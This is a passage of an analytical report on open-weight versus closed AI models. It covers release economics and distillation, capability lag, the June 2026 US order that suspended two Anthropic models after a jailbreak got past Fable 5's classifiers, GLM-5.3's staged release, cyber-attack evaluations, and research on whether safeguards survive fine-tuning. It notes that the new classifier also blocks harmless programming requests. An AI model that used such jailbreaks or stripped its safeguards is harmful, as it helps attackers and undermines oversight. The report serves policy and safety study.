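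By the condition set out at the start, publishing a model pays when the gains from complements and outside help exceed the lost profit. This assumes the model already exists, but someone has to pay to train it first, and licence fees from hosts are so far a small and uncertain way to recover that cost. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model".

Nvidia's motive for releasing open models is the easiest to explain. It sells chips to whoever runs the model and has almost no model sales to lose, so it publishes its Nemotron models and, according to Gee, has committed $26 billion to open-weight development. If 60 cents of each extra dollar of chip sales were profit (an invented figure), the programme would pay for itself after about $43 billion in extra sales, well under half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year to January 2025. Gee's argument that money paid to closed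 labs is money not spent on chips is doubtful, because those labs spend enormous sums on chips themselves. A better reason for Nvidia to favour open models is that the biggest labs can afford to switch to Google's or Amazon's chips, while the thousands of smaller companies running open models mostly can't.

For Alibaba, the complement is cloud computing. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports the company's own figures of over 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models, and some of the developers behind them will presumably rent Alibaba's computers. Few customers can run the largest model themselves, so if Alibaba opened it, rival clouds would get much of the business. The Max model's licence reduces that loss, which may be why Alibaba was willing to publish a Max model at all, so restrictive terms can lead to more published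 weights.

Meta has no comparable cloud business. Cheaper AI may help it a little by filling its social networks with more content and better assistants, but advertising pays for the models either way. The condition holds for Meta mainly because it gives up little by releasing them. Nolan notes that its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and a company that is behind has few sales to protect. Lerner and Tirole expected such companies to be the most tempted to release code. Muse Wonder also fits, since Meta withheld the one model it might be able to sell.

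By this reasoning, a start-up with no other business should keep its weights private. Moonshot published K3's weights anyway, apparently because it was short of chips. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), it stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it couldn't serve them. Moonshot lost no business when other companies served customers it had to turn away.

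Suppose customers want to spend $100 million a year on such a model, but the start-up has enough chips to meet only $40 million of that demand. It publishes the weights and asks hosts for 30 per cent of their sales, the most that Moonshot is reportedly seeking from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Other hosts meet the remaining $60 million of demand and take $10 million of the start-up's sales. The start-up collects $21 million in fees on their $70 million. If it had enough chips for everyone, it might lose $50 million in sales and collect only $15 million in fees. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Moonshot could lose its reason to publish as it buys more chips. The fees are also mostly hypothetical for now. DigitalOcean, a mid-sized American cloud company, has confirmed a commercial agreement, but the talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google were at an early stage in August.

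Other Chinese start-ups do sell services alongside their weights. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of 724 million yuan (about $100 million) in 2025, of which 534 million came from installing models on customers' own systems, according to Huxiu. DeepSeek sells access to the copy of its model that it hosts itself. According to leaked notes from an investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that outsiders can't run the model as cheaply as DeepSeek can. On the day it published new V4-Pro weights in August, DeepSeek announced that its peak price for output would rise from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens. The increase should make it easier for rival hosts to compete on price, and will test Liang's claim.

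RedMonk says that China, unlike the United States, treats open weights as a way to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that an $8 billion national fund helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. It doesn't break the sum down by company. Anthropic takes in that much in under seven weeks, so the fund alone can't buy a place at the frontier. But for a company of Zhipu's size, even a twentieth of the fund would equal four times its 2025 revenue, enough to keep publishing for a while when the condition implies it should stop.

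### Following the leader by distillation

Distillation makes it cheaper to stay close behind the leading models. A developer sends a leading model a large number of questions, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to produce the good ones. Five million answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens. At $20 per million tokens, roughly what Anthropic charges for output from Claude Opus 5.5, they would cost $200,000, while Gee estimates that a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The follower's total cost is higher than $200,000, because it still has to pretrain a capable base model before the answers are of much use.

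Companies openly distill their own models, as Google does to make its small Gemma models from Gemini, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, accusations that RedMonk calls "escalating if unsubstantiated". In late July 2026, within days of K3's launch, the Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser raised the possibility of banning US companies from using Chinese models. Because copyright law is unclear here too, the American labs mostly complain that distillation breaks their terms of service.

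Copying doesn't account for all of China's progress. According to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3全面开源*, Moonshot says changes to K3's design and training produced about 2.5 times as much capability per unit of computing power. Open developers also learn from each other. In an ordinary language model, every layer compares each word with all the words before it, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 both replace about three-quarters of these layers with ones that need less computation because they keep a running summary, and the two companies' versions of the replacement layer are closely related. Gee thinks open development at the frontier works through this exchange, with several well-funded labs each trying something different and publishing the results. The exchange answers the pull-request problem better than fine-tuning does. But Anthropic and OpenAI can read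 the same papers without publishing their own, so it helps everyone keep up and gives open developers no obvious way to get ahead.

Distillation has the same limit. A follower can't collect answers from an unreleased model, and closed labs can delay followers further by hiding their models' reasoning, banning suspicious accounts or keeping their best models in-house for longer.

### How long is the lag?

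Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on a combined index of many tests, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. Amazon Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

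Earlier releases show no steady trend in the lag. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains its own index, first found an average lag of three months, then four months for the period since January 2026, so the gap had, if anything, widened slightly.

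In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) extended a trend line on one popular index and projected that open models' lag behind closed ones would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the apparent catching up was in coding. Raschka published his figure of three months on 3 December.

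Open models take longer to catch up in some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in following the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. Mozilla found open and closed models close in building web pages but far apart in picking out several facts from a very long text, where a Gemini model scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent. On a test of professional work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, the unit used to rank chess players, which corresponds to winning about 63 per cent of head-to-head comparisons. That is a clear lead, but plenty of customers would give it up for a lower price.

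Public tests probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Developers can train for tests they have seen, and *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was nearly twice as large on private tests. Part of that difference may arise because some companies that host open models configure them badly, which lowers their scores. If the factor of two is right, a four-month lag on public tests corresponds to a true lag of about seven or eight months.

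For many buyers, none of this matters much. RedMonk argues that closed models became far more useful in November 2025, and it thinks open models reached that level in the spring or summer of 2026.

### Why the market figures disagree

RedMonk tracks 96 models and classes 51 per cent of them as open in some form. This percentage is based on the number of releases, so a model that nobody uses counts as much as Claude.

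OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many models, so its figures give some indication of which ones people use. One report that RedMonk cites put Chinese open-weight models at 4.5 per cent of business tokens there in early 2025 and 63 per cent by the summer of 2026. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But people use OpenRouter to compare models and prices. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, and these figures would not include that use.

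The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) presents nearly the opposite picture, in which three providers handle about 88 per cent of US companies' use of models through an API, the connection that lets one program call another. The article's author works for Reflection, an open-weight developer, and uses the figure to warn against dependence on a few firms. The figure comes from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and predates the strongest open models. It also excludes companies' use of DeepSeek on their own machines, because no API provider sees that use.

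The gap between closed and open model developers is widest in revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion in August. Zhipu's cloud service was at 1.7 billion yuan, roughly $240 million, a few months earlier. Yet Fireworks, an American company that mostly hosts open models, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

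Prices explain most of the gap between open models' share of tokens and their share of revenue. In the figures quoted at the start, open models had 20 per cent of the tokens and 4 per cent of the revenue. They earned 0.2 points of revenue per point of tokens, while closed models earned 1.2, so an average open token brought in a sixth as much as a closed one. At that ratio, even a 63 per cent share of tokens would bring open models only about 22 per cent of revenue. Closed models also get more of the work where mistakes are expensive, and customers will pay a lot to avoid them.

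In a Mozilla survey, 79 per cent of developers used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones and half used both, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach a finished product. Developers who gave up on open models mostly cited the work of running them. Companies such as Fireworks will run the models for a fee, as Amazon runs Valkey, so users again reach the open model through a cloud host.

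An investor cares about revenue, while a company choosing a supplier may care about token volume, since it indicates which models others have found good enough. Someone worried about misuse should look at capability, because a single downloaded copy of a model can be used to do harm without appearing in revenue or token figures.

### Three ways the market could develop

The evidence from 2026 best fits a market in which a few companies sell the most capable models and open models match them some months later. Gee expects open models to handle the great majority of tokens while closed ones keep a premium segment, which already describes the market fairly well. LeCun's prediction implies that the lag should shrink, but on broad averages it hasn't. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous capability, governments have perhaps three to eight months' warning before anyone can download a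 similar model, and less if the closed lab was slow to notice the capability.

Open-weight models looked close to parity with closed ones for a few weeks in the autumn, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which appeared on 23 October, scored 55 on one index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each at 53. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) wrote that this was the first time an open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, has said that open models will be the absolute winner if they reach the same level of capability, but they may not reach it.

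Parity between open and closed models might also slow the progress it depends on. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, argues that free models as good as the best closed ones would ruin the closed labs' business and leave them unable to raise money for research. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument. *Open-source communism*, a blog post replying to Ball, argues that customers would stay for the tools and integrations around a model, as they stay with Apple. That may save the labs' revenue, but Ball has a point about the developers who follow them. If these developers depend heavily on distillation and the leading labs' discoveries, they would slow down too once those labs ran short of money.

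Some evidence, including Muse Wonder and the new licences, points to a general retreat from publishing weights. American developers often take a hundred days or more to publish weights after announcing a model, if they publish them at all. But in the second half of 2026 Alibaba, Meta and Amazon all published larger models than they had before or had said they would. Politics also favoured release, as Google and OpenAI joined the open letter against restrictions a day after it came out and the US government decided against a ban. A general retreat would require nearly all well-funded developers to stop publishing weights, because one is enough to keep a strong open model available.

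The weak point in that reasoning is that most of the strongest open models come from a few Chinese companies. If Beijing stopped them, for example through stricter export rules, much of the retreat could happen at once. That would leave open models from Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Nvidia, about three months further behind the frontier by Raschka's figures. Moonshot's finances could have a similar effect more slowly.

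There would be good evidence of parity if an open model led on private tests across several kinds of work and stayed ahead after the next round of closed releases, or if closed models' prices fell to little more than the cost of running them. The earliest sign of a retreat from open weights would probably be a longer delay between a model's launch and the publication of its weights. Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3 and 12 with K3.1 Pro. If its next flagship takes a hundred days, or Alibaba goes back to selling Max only as a service, the best open models could fall further behind even while the number of open models keeps growing for some time.

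## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

While open models are still catching up, a government worried about a closed model can deal directly with the company that runs it. The US government did so hastily in June 2026, and Anthropic withdrew its two newest models three days after releasing them.

### Eighteen days

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stricter safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. The government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release,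 according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, then found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that hostile users, including foreign military intelligence services, could use the jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks.

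US officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and the two sides give different accounts of the calls. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official as saying that export controls came only "after begging them for hours to work with us". In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

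At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required a government export licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

The letter allowed American customers to keep their access, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Within hours, the company switched both models off for everyone and left its older models on.

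Anthropic's engineers and government officials then met or talked almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, more than 100 of them according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could check who would use it.

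Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, the model anyone could use, to block the behaviour Amazon had reported. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The department can send one without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has mostly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, and the breadth of this one is unprecedented.

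The department relied on two legal powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

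Both powers apply to exports, and it isn't obvious that Anthropic was exporting anything. US law defines "export" broadly. If a company in Chicago shows controlled blueprints to a visiting Canadian engineer, the law treats this as an export to Canada (a "deemed export"). But somebody in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the computers that run the model.

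*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. The weights are the easiest case, because anyone who has them has the technology itself. A control on weights would cover Anthropic's foreign engineers who work with them directly, but not its customers.

The models' answers are harder to classify. Export rules define "technology" as including information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. So a model that explained how to build such software might be exporting technology. But most answers are about things like holiday plans and spreadsheets, so the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The letter imposed the licence requirement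 on the models, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter never mentioned individual answers or specified which controlled items they might help to build.

That leaves access, which the order had to cover to reach customers. Supporters of the order can point out, as the export lawyer Loveless does in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. Harvard Law Review predicts that the department will also argue that access gives away part of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese developers would support that argument.

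The distillation argument makes sense as policy but is harder to defend as law. The same regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer it into something like the source code. Given that exclusion, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 a deemed export.

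The department's past advice is a bigger problem. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it told companies that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests they didn't already cover it. This is weaker evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. A rule about military intelligence in a few countries is also an odd basis for cutting off civilians in other countries, such as Canada.

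The critics have the better legal argument on customers' access, but no court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could send a similar letter at any time. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

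### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government and Anthropic disagreed about both the facts and the law. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos through Fable 5.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only routine abilities that many other models share. It gave weaker models the tests from Amazon's report, and they found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match Fable 5's most serious result. Almost 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

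Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But it named the models it had tested, so Amazon or the government could have refuted the conclusion if it was wrong. The government has published no comparable evidence. Kessler said officials had made their own assessment of the risk, and they may have known something they couldn't reveal. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether the shutdown was justified.

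The order was also poorly suited to the danger, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' citizenship, it could have complied fully and left the flawed version running for every American.

### What the government could stop

The case is a very clear test of whether a government can control a closed model, because one identifiable company, based in San Francisco, ran both models. The company also had federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, a sale that open hostility with the administration could have disrupted (Fortune, 2026). The case seems to have influenced OpenAI, which on 26 June limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government, though no public order required it to.

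Anthropic could also stop all use of the models in one evening because nobody outside the company had a copy that would keep working without its consent. The same control let it improve the safeguards for every user at once.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but someone who keeps trying could still get through. If one attempt in 100 succeeded at random, 100 attempts would give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, it can also see failed attempts and close the account. Much of the protection therefore comes from running the service and monitoring it.

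Whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere depends on who was right about the jailbreak. If Anthropic was right, they could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 and got the same help throughout the 18 days, so the order kept nothing from them. If the government was right, attackers could use the jailbroken Fable 5 for valuable abilities that no other public model had, and the order withheld those abilities until Anthropic fixed the problem. That benefit would still be temporary, because an order to Anthropic doesn't slow the development of the open models that trail its own.

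### What it cost lawful users

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. Some businesses had built it into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find every tool that called either model, including tools that automatically switched to the newest model, and to check whether a replacement met their customers' and regulators' requirements. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

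Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the order locked most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff there are foreign-born. This is probably an exaggeration, since the restriction didn't apply to citizens or permanent residents, and many foreign-born staff are one or the other. But the order could still have kept some of the people best able to fix the safeguards away from the model.

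Other harms will be harder to measure. Five US senators warned in an August letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that customers who can't predict when the US government will cut off an American model may choose a Chinese one. Zhipu (Z.ai) released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model without borders. A customer who downloads such a model avoids the risk of another shutdown but loses Anthropic's safeguards, so an order meant to improve safety could push some users towards models that no government can correct.

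The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which Fable 5 then passes to an older model. This is a much smaller burden than a worldwide outage. If the government had given Anthropic a few days to make the change while the model stayed online, lawful users would have lost very little, but any attacker who knew of the jailbreak could have used it in the meantime.

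### Who decides, and by what rules?

Lutnick gave Anthropic no detailed reasons on 12 June and published no standard that the company had to meet to get its models back. Kessler told Congress that the order hadn't gone through a review by other departments and didn't need one. When Lutnick partly relaxed it, he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Although no statute required it, Anthropic ended the dispute by promising the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its testers and computing power for its research.

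This much discretion would be worrying with any company, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The dispute may have had nothing to do with the June order, but without public reasons or a common standard, neither Anthropic nor its competitors can check whether it did.

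Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should have the power to block a model that outside testing showed to be unacceptably dangerous. The company repeated that view in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules would suit Anthropic, the only company to receive such an order in June, but they would also give the government a firmer legal basis for stopping Anthropic's next model.

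The case for discretion is that it's faster, since a jailbreak can spread online in a day and a regulation takes months. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but told Congress he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June relies on developers volunteering their models for review up to 30 days before release.

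A law could let the government act almost as quickly. The senators proposed a public framework that would still allow quick action, and asked what notice, deadlines and right of appeal a company would have. Congress could, for example, make an emergency order lapse after two weeks unless officials justified it to a judge, in secret if necessary.

It would also have to specify how serious a jailbreak must be, because Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model completely resistant to them. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The companies shouldn't be the only ones to score their own models, but a scale like this would at least have given Lutnick and Anthropic common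 criteria to argue from on 12 June.

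## GLM-5.3 and the rules for publishing model weights

The Beijing company Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, the day after the US order took Anthropic's two models offline. It published the weights under the MIT licence on 16 June (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Now that the weights are public, no official can take GLM-5.2 offline as Howard Lutnick did with Fable 5.

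GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and its files take up 1.51 terabytes, so it won't run on an ordinary PC. It uses only about 40 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed, but the machine still has to hold all of them. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could rent suitable hardware.

### Two weeks between announcement and release

Z.ai was more cautious with its next version, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the meantime, it sold access through its own service and let selected security partners work with the model in controlled environments. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that Z.ai published the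 weights on 28 August.

In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the new model has the same base as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, the further training a model gets after pretraining. At that stage, Z.ai writes, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding flaws, so it must have expected some improvement. But according to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it hadn't planned for the model to get so much better at turning a flaw into a working attack, called an exploit.

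| Test results published by Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: building exploits against Chrome's V8 engine (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 therefore matched the best American models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. The real gap may be larger, because Z.ai lists Fable 5 "w/ fallback". This is apparently the public version, which sends blocked requests to an older, weaker model.

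The two weeks probably did some good. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux, and it offered to scan open-source projects for free. But two weeks is a short time to fix software and get people to install the fixes. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay at the start, so the review looks more like preparation for a release than a decision about whether to release.

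The one lasting condition in GLM-5.3's licence is that a company whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion a year must pass a Z.ai security review before it sells access to the model. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.ai decides what the review covers, and that the condition doesn't apply to finished products with the model built in. The condition affects a few very large cloud companies and has no practical effect on a criminal with a private copy.

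GLM-5.3 also complicates any rule based on testing before release. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploitation scores by training it further after its weights were public. Few outsiders have the staff, training tasks and computers to do the same, but whoever approves the release of a set of weights is also approving a starting point for other people's versions.

### How long do defenders have?

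The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models trail closed ones at hacking, because the lag gives defenders time to prepare. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well.

It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which ranged from jobs for a data analyst with little security knowledge to jobs for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

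AISI also let the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack alone. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

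AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated network also has no defenders trying to remove the attacker, so a real attack would be harder. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

A full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could afford about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, although extra attempts don't help with a step the model can't do.

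The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got much the same result in its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities, a lag of four months, and with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but the model did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI test of rewriting software tools in another programming language.

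The lag also depends on whether one counts a first success or a reliable one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of Moonshot's model in July, days before Moonshot published the weights. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, so an open model followed within about four months. That first success may be all an attacker needs if they can retry cheaply and quietly. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never achieved arbitrary code execution on the target, which the best closed models managed in about 20 of 41 tasks.

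GLM-5.3 came out after these studies. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks it first among open models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities. The index combines tests differently from AISI, so the 6-7 month figure doesn't show that the gap is widening again. But the cyber lag seems longer than the three months Raschka found for open models' general abilities in early December.

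Closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off broke into a much better protected simulated network in every completed run. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by October. If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone could download a model with similar abilities by about May 2027.

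### What a publisher gives up

When Z.ai uploaded GLM-5.3's weights, it kept control of its own service but lost the power to monitor, correct or withdraw copies on other people's machines. It had acknowledged this loss when it announced the model.

Anthropic fixed Fable 5 by adding a classifier between the model and all its users. If someone had found a serious jailbreak in GLM-5.3 the day after its release, Z.ai could have published a safer version and asked everyone to switch, but people who wanted to exploit the jailbreak would have had good reason to keep the old one.

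The trained refusals come with the weights, but GLM-5.2's were inconsistent even before release. CAISI gave the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. It refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it as an agent, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The nonprofit SaferAI tested it on offensive hacking and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model probably refused more of CAISI's 30 requests because their malicious purpose was obvious, while a task with no stated purpose may look the same whether an attacker or a security team sends it.

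CAISI tested the model as Z.ai published it. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something like an email so that somebody's AI agent obeys them. CAISI tried publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. This protection may last longer in practice than refusals do, because it protects the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it. Refusals restrict that person, so they work only if that person leaves them in place.

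### Can safeguards survive modification?

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that stay in place after further training, but early methods were less durable than they first appeared. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested published defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat them.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start seems to work better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models lost no measurable ability on unrelated tasks. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times better than earlier defences. But they could still use dangerous information if it was included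 in the question, so the method protects less well when a model can search for documents.

Filtering also requires the developer to recognise the dangerous texts among trillions of words. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues instead steered one kind of knowledge into a separate set of parameters during training, then deleted those parameters. They tested this on biology knowledge in a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an older removal method. That is real progress, but restoring it can still take little compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since pointed to newer work by his company and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open weights safer.

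All this helps more with biology than with hacking. A developer can leave out a good deal of virology without making the model worse at office work. But a security flaw is a mistake in a program, and a model that can't recognise such mistakes is a poor programmer. GLM-5.3's coding and hacking abilities rose together. Z.ai's training rewarded the model for building exploits. A developer could choose not to do this, which might slow the growth of the most dangerous skills but would also give defenders a weaker tool.

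Safeguards may not last, so testers should assume before a release that somebody will remove them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI staff trained a copy to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. This copy still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk level. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, so the results don't show what the model could do without them. Even OpenAI's approach measures only what its staff could achieve at the time, and better training methods or tools may later make the same weights more capable.

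### What European, Californian and Chinese rules require

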